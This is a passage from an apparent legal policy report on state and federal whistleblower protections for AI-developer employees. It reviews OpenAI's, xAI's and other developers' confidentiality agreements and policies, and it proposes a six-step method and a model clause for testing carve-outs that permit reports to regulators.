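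Section 1102.5 forbids employers from adopting a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports, but doesn't mention contracts. A company could argue that an individually signed agreement isn't a policy, though a template it gives to all its staff looks very much like one. SB 53 removes this doubt for covered employees by separately banning contracts that prevent them from making reports under section 1102.5.

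The section also doesn't apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information", an exception that an AI developer would cite. An engineer who copies a test log into her complaint may therefore lose the protection she would have had if she had described the false statement in her own words. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets helps, because she is reporting a suspected violation to state officials, but it protects her from trade secret claims and not from dismissal. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, which is another reason it matters whether she counts as a covered employee.

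### New York's public-danger ground

New York's Labor Law 740 sets a much lower threshold. The version that took effect in January 2022, reprinted in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, protects a worker who discloses a practice that she reasonably believes either violates the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It doesn't require a minimum number of victims, so the poison that could kill 20 people at a party should qualify. The law also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

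Before 2022, a worker generally had to show both a violation and a danger. According to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System, courts had routinely dismissed cases about violations that didn't endanger public health, and legislators wanted to protect the workers who reported them too. Their main concern was violations of this kind, such as tax evasion, but separating the two grounds also helped people who report a danger that isn't illegal.

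However, Labor Law 740 forbids retaliation but doesn't expressly ban or void confidentiality clauses. If the company withheld the researcher's severance pay or sued her over a protected report, she could argue that this was retaliation. A court would probably be sympathetic, but a researcher in California would have a more direct argument, because that state bans contracts that prevent such reports.

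### New York's condition that workers tell their employer first

A New York worker who reports to a public body must normally have made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor about the problem, and given the employer a reasonable chance to correct it. There are five exceptions. She needn't do this if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
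- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare;
- she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to physical harm to her or someone else;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem.

The last exception fits the researcher's situation almost exactly, because her managers have seen the pathogen result and intend to release the model anyway. She may also be able to use the first exception if the release is only days away. She should keep a record of what her managers knew and when, since the company may later say it was still deciding what to do.

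New York's condition differs from the notice duties in the BlueLinx and Activision agreements, which the SEC challenged. It requires an employee to raise the problem with a supervisor, but not to disclose that she will go to the authorities or which documents she will send. If she skips this step and no exception applies, she loses the statute's protection, but skipping it doesn't itself breach her contract. The condition can still expose her, because the person who complained to a supervisor will be the obvious suspect when the attorney general writes to the company.

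A developer shouldn't copy New York's notice condition into its agreements. The company would risk violating Rule 21F-17(a) if the clause covered reports to the SEC, and the clause would be stricter than New York law if it left out the state's exceptions. A carve-out can instead reduce the problem with wording such as: "I may report without telling the Company before or afterwards, and the Company will not rely on my failure to tell it in any dispute." Labor Law 740 expressly preserves an employee's rights under her contract, so a court would probably hold the company to this promise.

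### Whether the RAISE Act protects whistleblowers

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027. Summaries disagree on whether it protects whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that New York "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely", while AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists protections for employees who report safety concerns. The law firm is probably right, because it compared the three states' whistleblower rules directly and the wiki gives only a one-line description. A cautious employee would assume that the RAISE Act itself does not protect her.

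It would still help her, because she can report a breach of the RAISE Act as a violation of law under Labor Law 740. Section 740 already lets her report a danger that breaks no law, under a standard that is easier to meet than California's.

### Illinois from January 2027

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, with whistleblower provisions that closely follow California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a frontier developer may not adopt policies or contracts that prevent covered employees from disclosing a violation of the act or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The threshold is the same as California's. Employees may use the Illinois attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, so the attorney general is an intended recipient of these disclosures.

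Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the employee, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's channel as an improvement on California's approach. Illinois's law is narrower in some respects. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which weakens the security engineer's claim to be a covered employee. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only "frontier" models, while California's whistleblower sections also cover a frontier developer's smaller models. The act doesn't require large developers to have a safety framework until 2028, so employees can't report a breach of that duty before then.

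SB 315 doesn't let individuals sue, according to Morrison Foerster, so a researcher who lost her job would need another statute. The Illinois Whistleblower Act lets employees sue over retaliation. Since January 2025 it has protected those who report in good faith a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as those who report violations. SB 315 also amends that act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of illegality, with New York as the exception, but Illinois seems to be another. The Whistleblower Act may well protect the report about the poison even though SB 315 doesn't.

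### Reporting to another state's attorney general

The researcher may want to write to the attorney general of a state where she doesn't work, perhaps because her company has its headquarters there. Specimen B should cover such a letter, since "state" isn't limited to her own state. Whether a statute also protects her depends mainly on the law that governs her employment.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that isn't illegal? | Which attorneys general? |
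|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Yes, above the threshold | Almost certainly only California's |
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | No | Probably any state's |
| New York, Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Yes | Probably any state's |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Yes, above the threshold | Illinois's, through its hotline |
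| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Yes | Probably any state's |

A New York employee could report a breach of California's SB 53 to California's attorney general under New York Labor Law 740, which defines a public body to include any state law enforcement agency and counts violations of any state's statutes. A California employee who reports a danger to New York's attorney general has weaker protection, because "the Attorney General" in a California statute almost certainly means California's, and another state's official isn't a "federal authority". She should report to California's attorney general instead.

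An employee who works remotely from Texas for a San Francisco developer may fall outside both states' whistleblower laws. The Institute for Law & AI says that California's law covers only people with employment contracts under California law, and the Texas Whistleblower Act protects only public employees. She could argue that her employer made an illegal contract in California, since section 1107.1 restricts what frontier developers may put in their contracts and has no requirement about where the employee lives. But courts are often reluctant to apply one state's employment law to work done in another, so this argument may fail. A carve-out covering reports to "any state attorney general, wherever I work" would give all the company's American staff the same permission.

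### Federal preemption

A federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) said the three states had essentially created a national framework "even without federal action". Congress doesn't seem to have overridden their laws since then. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

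SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The second exception could matter to a researcher who tests a model for the military, if the contract restricts what her employer's staff may disclose.

If Congress preempted state regulation of advanced AI, the effect on whistleblowers would depend on the statute's wording. If SB 53's duties on developers were removed, covered employees would have no breaches of those duties to report, though the separate protection for reports of danger might survive. California's section 1102.5 and New York's Labor Law 740 would be safer from preemption because they apply to every industry. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not fully replace the lost protections because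 it leaves out violations of state law. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add those violations to the Act, along with reports to state attorneys general. A developer's carve-out would normally remain in force, because preempting state AI rules doesn't cancel a permission the company has given in a contract.

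## What AI developers' agreements have said

A contract's permission to report wrongdoing may still apply after the law changes, but outsiders can seldom check whether an AI developer has given one, because developers rarely publish their confidentiality agreements. Most of the public evidence comes from a 2024 complaint about OpenAI, developers' whistleblowing policies, and a lawsuit in which xAI quoted its own agreement.

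### The complaint about OpenAI

On 1 July 2024 the lawyer Stephen Kohn wrote to the SEC's chairman on behalf of one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers and asked for an investigation of the company's agreements. Kohn had already filed a formal complaint, which is confidential. The letter became public on 13 July, when the Washington Post reported on it. According to his firm's summary, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), it alleges that:

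- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC;
- employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- employees had to waive whistleblower awards.

The SEC has penalised other companies for requiring employees to get consent before disclosing information or to waive whistleblower awards. A duty to keep the agreement itself confidential would make such requirements harder to discover, because an employee who obeyed it couldn't send the SEC a copy and might hesitate to show it to a lawyer.

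These allegations are not findings. The letter, as quoted in Legal Dive, says the SEC received "significant documentation", but the firm's summary doesn't quote the clauses, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had an explicit rule about federal authorities or a general ban on disclosure without consent, like Brink's. The firm also has an interest in the outcome, since it represents the whistleblowers and may earn a share of any award.

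Luskin (2024), who worked for Kohn's firm at the time, writes in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* that the agreements may also have violated the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These claims look weaker than the one under Rule 21F-17(a), because leaving out the notice of trade secret immunity is not an offence and the section of Sarbanes-Oxley she cites mainly covers listed companies, which OpenAI isn't.

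Kohn also argued that a securities regulator should care about AI safety. He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he read as making every federal agency responsible for mitigating AI's risks. The order never extended Rule 21F-17(a) to reports of danger, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### OpenAI's reply and the Senate's questions

OpenAI replied in July that its policy protected employees' rights to make "protected disclosures" and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The statement about disclosures is about as vague as Specimen C.

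On 1 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had voided its non-disparagement terms in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). He said it had also voided provisions that let it cancel vested equity (shares an employee had already earned), and that it had never used that power. His statement confirms that the non-disparagement terms existed, but not that they lacked an exception for the SEC. It also doesn't address the alleged consent requirement or award waiver.

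On the same day, Senator Chuck Grassley sent Altman three questions (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and requested copies of any new versions. He asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. He also asked about any SEC investigations of OpenAI in that period and their outcomes.

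The question about requests was a good way to test the consent allegation, because a company that enforced a consent rule would probably have records of employees asking for consent. An answer of zero would have proved little, though, since employees who were afraid to identify themselves would not have asked. Grassley wanted answers by 15 August. His staff had already requested records twice in July, and his spokeswoman said OpenAI had not yet provided them. No public reply to the three questions is known.

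In response to the letter, OpenAI's spokeswoman told the press that the company's policy protected employees' right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". The version of the policy that OpenAI (2024) published that October covers only agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations", so it probably excludes the American AI safety institute, which her description would include.

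Five other senators had asked OpenAI to remove "any other provisions" that could penalise employees for raising concerns, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. One of their examples was a power to stop employees from selling shares when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual (NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*), and it repeated that it would not cancel vested equity. Neither commitment addresses share sales. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell without its help, so an employee could keep all her shares and still be unable to sell them.

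The SEC declined to say whether it had received a complaint, and AIWI found no public disclosure of any action on it. Foot Locker's settlement in May 2026 was the first of its kind since January 2025, so the SEC evidently did not settle such a case with OpenAI between those dates. The lack of a settlement doesn't clear OpenAI, because the SEC can close an investigation without announcing it, or never open one.

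### OpenAI's published policy

OpenAI (2026) published a longer version of its policy on 12 January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

| Provision on outside reports | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities named | SEC, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, National Labor Relations Board | The same, plus Congress and the California attorney general |
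| Other authorities | Agencies that enforce laws | Also bodies "authorized to receive reports under applicable law" |
| Dangers that break no law | Not mentioned | "Potentially catastrophic safety issues", as an example |
| Documents | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |
| Notice before a report | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Notice after a report | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Whistleblower awards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

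Under the new policy, employees are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority". The policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The safety researcher's pathogen result easily meets that definition, even if no law forbids the release.

It is less certain whom she may tell. If she works in California, she could argue that SB 53 authorises the American institute, as a "federal authority", to receive her report. The UK AI Security Institute is less likely to qualify, since no statute gives it the job of receiving such reports. A European appendix adds "national or EU authorities", which could include the EU AI Office, but a researcher in San Francisco would have to rely on the main text, which mentions only national, federal, state and local bodies. Her best argument for being allowed to report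 to the British and European bodies is that the policy introduces its list of outside authorities with "include", so the list may not be complete.

The new policy is also worse on documents. The 2024 version let staff "provide documents or other information" to agencies. The 2026 version doesn't mention documents in its section on outside reports, and it lists taking documents outside OpenAI's IT system as a form of theft "unless protected by law". That savings language leaves the researcher unsure whether she may attach her test log.

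### What other developers publish

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, reviewed the whistleblowing policies of eight companies, not including Microsoft. It found no public policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Alibaba's code of ethics refers to whistleblower rules and directs employees to the company's compliance officer. Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute could not find it. Google counted its code, which describes reporting channels and bans retaliation, as a public whistleblowing policy, but the institute did not.

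Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy explains how to report internally a suspected failure to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks. This could help an employee who sees the company break a safety promise that isn't a legal requirement. But Anthropic handles violations of law under other policies, which it had not published then. Nasdaq requires listed companies to publish a code of conduct, so Anthropic's November 2026 listing should have made more of its rules public, though not necessarily its employee agreements.

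xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since most whistleblowing policies apply mainly to a company's own workers and OpenAI publishes its own anyway. xAI has said publicly that its employees can raise concerns with "relevant government agencies regarding imminent threats to public safety". This covers dangers that break no law, and the agency doesn't have to enforce anything. But the company could argue that no threat is imminent until somebody plans an attack. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of critical incidents, but that is a channel for telling xAI.

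Developers' descriptions of their policies may overstate the protection they offer. In the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 survey, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all said that they fully protected disclosures to outside parties, which under the survey's wording could include journalists and civil-society groups. In a note to the institute, however, OpenAI cited only its wording about agencies that enforce laws. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's answers may also be broader than their policies. xAI said only that it protected reports to a "competent regulatory authority", a term that does not cover AI safety institutes.

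### xAI's employee agreement

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer it accused of copying trade secrets before leaving for OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) quotes the agreement that the company requires every employee to sign. The agreement covers "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to xAI and still applies after an employee leaves. Employees may disclose such information only if their work requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it. They also agree that even a threatened breach would cause "immediate and irreparable injury", which would help xAI get an injunction.

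Under those terms alone, she would need an officer's permission to send a test log to the SEC, as employees did at Brink's. But the agreement may well contain a carve-out that xAI had no reason to quote in a lawsuit about trade secrets. The complaint therefore doesn't show that the agreement violates Rule 21F-17(a).

xAI's exit paperwork could expose a whistleblower even with a carve-out. The company can require departing employees to certify that they have complied with the agreement. If they have used a personal computer or email account to send confidential information, they must give xAI a copy, delete the original and let the company check the system. A researcher who had emailed a test log to a regulator from her personal account would reveal her report by complying. A carve-out that said only "nothing here prohibits me from reporting" might leave these duties in place, as Activision's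 left its notice clause in place. xAI's form would need to exempt copies sent to the authorities.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li not to violate any term of the agreement or the exit certification. His case did not involve whistleblowing, but it shows that xAI is willing to go to court over these documents. An employee facing a similar order for reporting a danger would have to persuade the judge that xAI's public statement about "imminent threats" limits what the company can enforce.

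### When a policy is more generous than the contract

OpenAI employees could face the same problem. According to a page OpenAI published with its new policy, revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited under confidentiality agreements", subject to the right to make "protected disclosures". The agreements match the policy if that phrase means any report the policy allows, but they are much narrower if it means only reports that a statute protects. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses have carve-outs for "internal or regulator disclosures". Congress isn't a regulator, so the policy may allow a report to Congress that the agreements forbid.

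The contract normally carries more legal weight than the policy because both sides have agreed to it. An American court may treat a policy as a binding promise, especially if an employee has relied on it, but many employers state that their policies create no contractual rights. The agreement may also allow changes only by signed amendment. The employee would argue that a company can't tell her she is free to report and then sue her for doing so. That is a good defence that many judges would probably accept, but like the public-policy argument, it helps her only once the company has sued. The SEC also did not accept D. E. Shaw's generous email as a cure for the firm's restrictive contracts.

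Former employees are in a weaker position than current ones. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements continue to bind them, but its policy defines "OpenAI Personnel" as employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to the company. Only the European appendix expressly adds former employees. A researcher who resigns over the pathogen test and writes to an authority a month later may therefore still be bound by the agreement but no longer protected by the policy.

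The company can also change the policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court let an employer end an indefinite job-security policy after a reasonable time, as long as it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits employees had already earned. An AI developer could probably withdraw a whistleblowing policy on similar terms. An employee who had already reported would have a strong argument that the old version protected her, but one who was still gathering evidence would not. A change can remove a permission without many outsiders noticing, as happened when OpenAI removed one concerning documents.

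A developer could fix most of this by adding a sentence to its agreements: "I may make any report allowed by the Company's whistleblowing policy, as it stood when I signed or as it stands when I report, whichever allows more, even after I leave." It would still have to fill gaps in the policy itself, such as the lack of permission to send documents.

### What public commitments are worth

A public policy is still useful. A lawyer can read it before a client has to reveal anything, and an employee can use it as evidence if the company later claims her report breached her agreement. Breaking a public promise would also embarrass the company, which may deter it from suing even if the promise isn't legally binding.

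However, a policy doesn't show what is in the separation agreement of someone who left two years ago, or in terms that a senior researcher negotiated individually. A missing policy also doesn't show that a company's contracts are restrictive, since Google or Meta may use an excellent carve-out that nobody outside the company has seen. Lawsuits occasionally make the agreements public, as when xAI attached several employee agreements to its complaint against OpenAI, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. Developers could instead publish the carve-outs from their current and past templates. This would do them little harm, since a carve-out contains no trade secrets and every new employee receives a copy anyway.

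## How to test a carve-out, with a worked example

A developer's own lawyers or board can already check its carve-outs, and outsiders could too if the developer published them. American inspectors general, who audit government agencies from within, have recently examined many federal confidentiality agreements, and parts of their method would also work for an AI developer.

### How inspectors general have checked federal agreements

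The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 bars federal agencies from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against their staff unless the agreement contains a set passage, known as the anti-gag provision. The passage states that the agreement does not override employees' existing rights, including the right to tell an inspector general about a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In March 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley asked all inspectors general to check whether their agencies used the provision.

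The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) read 22 agreements that employees and contractors of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had signed between August 2018 and April 2024. According to TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve Compliance With the Anti-Gag Provision* (2025), 17 didn't mention the anti-gag provision and five contained only part of it. Nearly 7,000 people sign such agreements with the IRS each year. TIGTA doesn't explain how it chose the 22, so we can't reliably estimate the failure rate for the rest from them. The IRS later corrected its templates.

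An earlier Grassley report, summarised in Whistleblowers Blog's *Report Reveals Federal Agencies' Non-Disclosure Policies Violate the WEPA*, found that of 15 departments, only the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, could document that it had implemented the provision. Reviewers should therefore read signed agreements as well as policies.

The inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked for a different failure, a missing notice to employees. The government added the provision to its standard form for classified information in July 2013, and agencies had to notify people who had signed the old version. NRC OIG's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) reports that a search of the agency's records found no such notice, so the NRC could not enforce the form against more than 1,800 employees. The inspectors also read three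 memoranda and a template that the NRC used with other agencies, and all four lacked the provision.

Federal agencies may correct an old agreement by email. NRC OIG later recorded that the NRC had emailed "all 1,379 affected employees" in December 2024, but OIG did not explain why the number was so much lower than before.

Checking for a fixed passage is quick, and two reviewers should get the same result. It shows whether an agency has met one legal requirement, but not whether the missing words silenced anyone. For example, the IRS commissioner had emailed all employees about the provision in July 2023, while the forms still lacked it. The check also can't show whether employees understand the passage, which is dense and legalistic. Neither inspector general describes testing this, and NRC OIG inferred from the lack of notification that employees were unaware of their rights.

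The passage would do much less for a private developer's staff. It preserves rights that come from statutes. Federal employees have a statute that protects reports of danger, but many private employees don't. A developer could copy the passage word for word and pass the check, yet the safety researcher might be little better off than under Specimen C. To test a private agreement, reviewers have to work out what its wording allows, which takes six steps.

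### Step 1: Find every clause the carve-out must override

Reviewers first need to collect every document that could keep a worker silent, and a company may not know how many it has. NSA OIG's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency could not produce a list of its nondisclosure agreements. Inspectors searched the agency's files for words such as "nondisclosure" and found five such agreements, none of which contained the full current whistleblower provision. They also found five agreements with other titles that implied a duty of secrecy, and a system that treated acknowledging an electronic briefing sheet as signing a confidentiality agreement.

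At an AI developer, the search should include offer letters, consulting agreements, share-grant terms, interview forms, exit certificates and old versions that still bind people. It should also include policies. SEC staff examining investment firms in 2016 read compliance manuals and codes of ethics as well as employment and severance agreements, according to the SEC's *Examining Whistleblower Rule Compliance* (2016).

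In each document, reviewers mark the confidentiality clause, any non-disparagement clause, any duty to return or delete files, and the penalties for a breach. They then check whether the carve-out overrides each one. This is unclear in Specimen A, because "nothing here" could refer to the paragraph, the section or the whole agreement.

### Step 2: Look for terms that undo the permission

A generous carve-out can fail because of a term elsewhere. Reviewers look for five kinds of terms that the SEC has penalised companies for using: a duty to get consent (KBR), a duty to give notice (BlueLinx), a waiver of whistleblower awards (Foot Locker), permission only to answer an agency's questions (J.P. Morgan), and a required statement that the worker has made no report (CBRE).

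OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, used a similar list when it reviewed settlements between whistleblowers and employers. Its memo, *New policy guidelines for approving settlement agreements in whistleblower cases* (Garrahan, 2016), adds a term that lets a worker collect an award but requires the worker to give part of it to the employer. The memo also mentions fixed damages for a breach that far exceed the employer's likely loss. OSHA has archived the memo and may no longer follow it, but both terms are still worth looking for.

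The closest precedent for this step is the State Department inspector general's 2015 review of the department's 30 largest contractors. According to POGO's *Report Finds Shaky Whistleblower Support by Big Contractors*, all 30 restricted the disclosure of company information, and 13 required employees to notify the company if a government auditor or investigator contacted them. Five had non-disparagement terms. Only six told employees that they could go directly to federal authorities. Every contractor said it had never enforced its terms against someone who reported wrongdoing to the government, but the inspector general did not verify this.

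A developer that sells to federal agencies has another reason to run this check. Congress bars agencies from funding contracts with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop staff from lawfully reporting fraud, waste or abuse to designated investigators. State Department OIG's *Use of Confidentiality Agreements by a Department of State Contractor* (2018) found that the contractor MSA Security's agreement made no exception for such reports. It recommended that the department terminate MSA's contracts unless the company promptly fixed the agreement and told its employees. Losing federal sales could cost a developer far more than the $1,000 per agreement that Foot Locker paid. But an exception for fraud, waste and abuse wouldn't necessarily cover the researcher's report of danger.

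### Step 3: List who may report what, to whom and how

Reviewers next make four lists from the carve-out: the people it covers, the permitted recipients, the permitted subjects and the permitted acts. Separate lists keep reviewers from overlooking a narrow category because another is broad.

KBR's rewritten form, as reproduced by the law firm Seyfarth, allows reports to "any governmental agency or entity". But it covers only possible violations of federal law and disclosures that federal whistleblower provisions protect. The researcher could therefore probably tell the UK AI Security Institute about securities fraud in New York, but she couldn't tell California's attorney general about a breach of California's SB 53.

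The list of acts should separate making a report from answering questions and handing over documents. The list of people should include former employees and contractors, as well as anyone who helps a colleague report, for instance by explaining a test log to her. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect such helpers in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which doesn't explicitly mention them.

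### Step 4: Run fixed scenarios through the text

A scenario specifies where the worker is employed, what her job is, what she knows, whom she contacts and what she sends. Reviewers should write their scenarios before reading the carve-out, so that they don't pick ones it handles well. They should use the same scenarios for every agreement they compare.

In this example, the safety researcher works in San Francisco under a California-law contract, and she is a covered employee under SB 53. She sends a written description of the pathogen result without attachments. There are two versions of the facts:

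- **Legal violation:** Her company has told investors and the public that the model passed the test, and it is about to sell the model in the EU without safeguards. She reasonably suspects securities fraud and breaches of SB 53 and the EU AI Act.
- **Danger report:** The company has made no claims about the test, and she knows of no law that the release would break. The pathogen could spread widely enough to meet SB 53's threshold.

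### Step 5: Record three different results

For each combination of recipient and subject, reviewers record one of three results. "Words" means the most natural reading of the carve-out allows the report. "Outside law" means the carve-out doesn't clearly allow the report, but a statute or rule probably stops the company from enforcing its confidentiality clause. "Neither" means neither the carve-out nor outside law clearly allows the report, although the researcher may still have an argument.

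It helps to keep the first two separate, even though the company can't lawfully stop the report in either case. An employee reading the contract sees only the words, and outside law varies with her job and location. Having two reviewers work independently also helps, because if two lawyers disagree about a cell, an engineer will probably be unsure about it too.

### Step 6: Ask staff without legal training

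Lawyers can't judge how the agreement looks to a non-lawyer. Reviewers should give several employees the whole agreement, describe a scenario and ask whether they could send the result to each recipient. Before anyone explains the clause, the employees should answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" and point to the words they relied on.

If someone answers "no" when the words allow the report, the drafting has failed, even if a court would find it clear. A "yes" when the result is "Neither" is more dangerous for the employee, because she could report and then be sued. Wrong "no" answers are probably more common, as they were in the survey about non-compete clauses. Ten people are enough to expose a confusing phrase but not to estimate how many employees would misread it.

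Someone outside the company should collect the answers anonymously. Otherwise, an employee who asks careful questions about the AI Office may seem to be planning to write to it.

### Results for Specimens A, B and C

The table applies steps 4 and 5 to the three specimens. CAISSI is the American AI safety institute, formerly CAISI.

| Recipient | Subject | Specimen A | Specimen B | Specimen C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
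| SEC | Legal violation | Words | Words | Outside law |
| SEC | Danger report | Outside law | Outside law | Outside law |
| CAISSI | Legal violation | Outside law | Outside law | Outside law |
| CAISSI | Danger report | Outside law | Outside law | Outside law |
| UK AI Security Institute | Legal violation | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| UK AI Security Institute | Danger report | Neither | Neither | Neither |
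| EU AI Office | Legal violation | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| EU AI Office | Danger report | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| California attorney general | Legal violation | Outside law | Words | Outside law |
| California attorney general | Danger report | Outside law | Words | Outside law |

The carve-outs' wording allows the report in only four of the 30 cells, one under Specimen A and three under Specimen B. Outside law allows it in another 14, and neither clearly allows it in the remaining 12.

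The least obvious result is probably the one for a danger report sent to the SEC under Specimen B, which doesn't limit the subject. The SEC takes complaints about securities violations, so a letter that alleges none is hard to describe as a charge. People complain to an attorney general about almost anything, so the same wording is more likely to cover a danger report sent there.

Thirteen of the 14 "Outside law" results depend on California's statutes. The exception is a report of securities fraud to the SEC under Specimen C, where Rule 21F-17(a) is enough on its own. The CAISSI results are the least certain because they depend on SB 53's undefined term "federal authority".

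Small changes to the facts change many results, even when the wording of the specimens stays the same. If an engineer outside the safety team makes the same reports, she may not be a covered employee, and eight danger-report cells change from "Outside law" to "Neither". The same eight cells change if the researcher's model helps with a poison that could kill only 20 people, because that is below SB 53's threshold. In either case, 20 of the 30 results are "Neither".

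Working abroad can give the researcher more legal freedom to report. If she worked in London, British law would probably allow her to report the danger to the UK AI Security Institute under all three specimens. If she worked in Dublin, EU law would do the same for her report of an AI Act breach to the AI Office.

Attaching the test log would make even the four "Words" results less certain, since neither Specimen A nor Specimen B mentions documents.

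### An improved clause

The clause below is also a constructed example. It combines wording from the earlier proposals with fixes for the failures the six steps can detect.

| Wording | Failure it repairs |
|---|---|
| "This clause prevails over every other term of this agreement and over every other Company agreement or policy." | A carve-out that covers only one section, or that another document contradicts, as at D. E. Shaw |
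| "While I work for the Company and afterwards, I may communicate with any public authority, legislator or official in a place where the Company operates or offers its models, whether or not they enforce any law." | Specimen B's limits to American agencies and to enforcers, and policies that cover only current staff |
| "These always include the SEC, CAISSI, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, every state attorney general, and any body that takes over their work." | Doubt about whether a particular body counts, and lists that go out of date |
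| "I may tell them about a possible violation of any law. I may also tell them about what I reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law." | Specimen A's limit to securities law, and D. E. Shaw's limit to violations |
| "I may contact them first, answer their questions, give them documents, and help someone else do so." | "File a charge", permission only to answer questions, and silence about documents |
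| "I need not ask or tell the Company, before or afterwards. The Company will not require me to say whether I have made a report or to hand over my copy of it." | Consent and notice duties, statements like CBRE's, and exit certificates like xAI's |
| "The Company will not sue me, withhold or cancel my pay or shares, stop me from selling shares, or otherwise penalise me for doing what this clause allows." | Penalties that would make the permission too expensive to use |
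| "I keep all of any award that a government programme pays me for information." | Award waivers, and terms that make a worker share an award with her employer |

For the researcher, this clause changes all ten combinations of recipient and subject to "Words". It may still do badly at step 6, because "substantial and specific danger" is a lawyer's phrase, and an employee might think it requires proof of an imminent attack. The developer could add an example, such as a test showing that a model helps an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. That would lengthen a clause already much longer than any of the specimens, and some employees won't finish reading it. A one-page summary could help, as long as it doesn't contradict the clause.

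The researcher may also cancel the promise in the first sentence if she later signs a separation agreement that cancels all earlier promises. The sample settlement from OSHA (2016) includes optional wording that extends its carve-out to "any separate agreement", but a developer should still repeat the full clause in every new agreement.

People who signed an old template also need an amendment. Federal agencies can send an email instead because government guidance specifically allows it, but an email wasn't enough for D. E. Shaw.

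### Legal privilege

A developer's lawyers will object that the clause lets staff give away confidential legal advice. They have a point. Inside Government Contracts' *SEC and State OIG Allege That Contractors' Policies, Procedures, and Agreements Suppress* (2015) complained that neither the KBR order nor the State Department review had dealt with a company's need to protect privileged conversations during an internal investigation. The clause can add a limit:

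"I will not disclose confidential legal advice given to the Company. A fact or test result is not legal advice just because a lawyer asked for it or received it."

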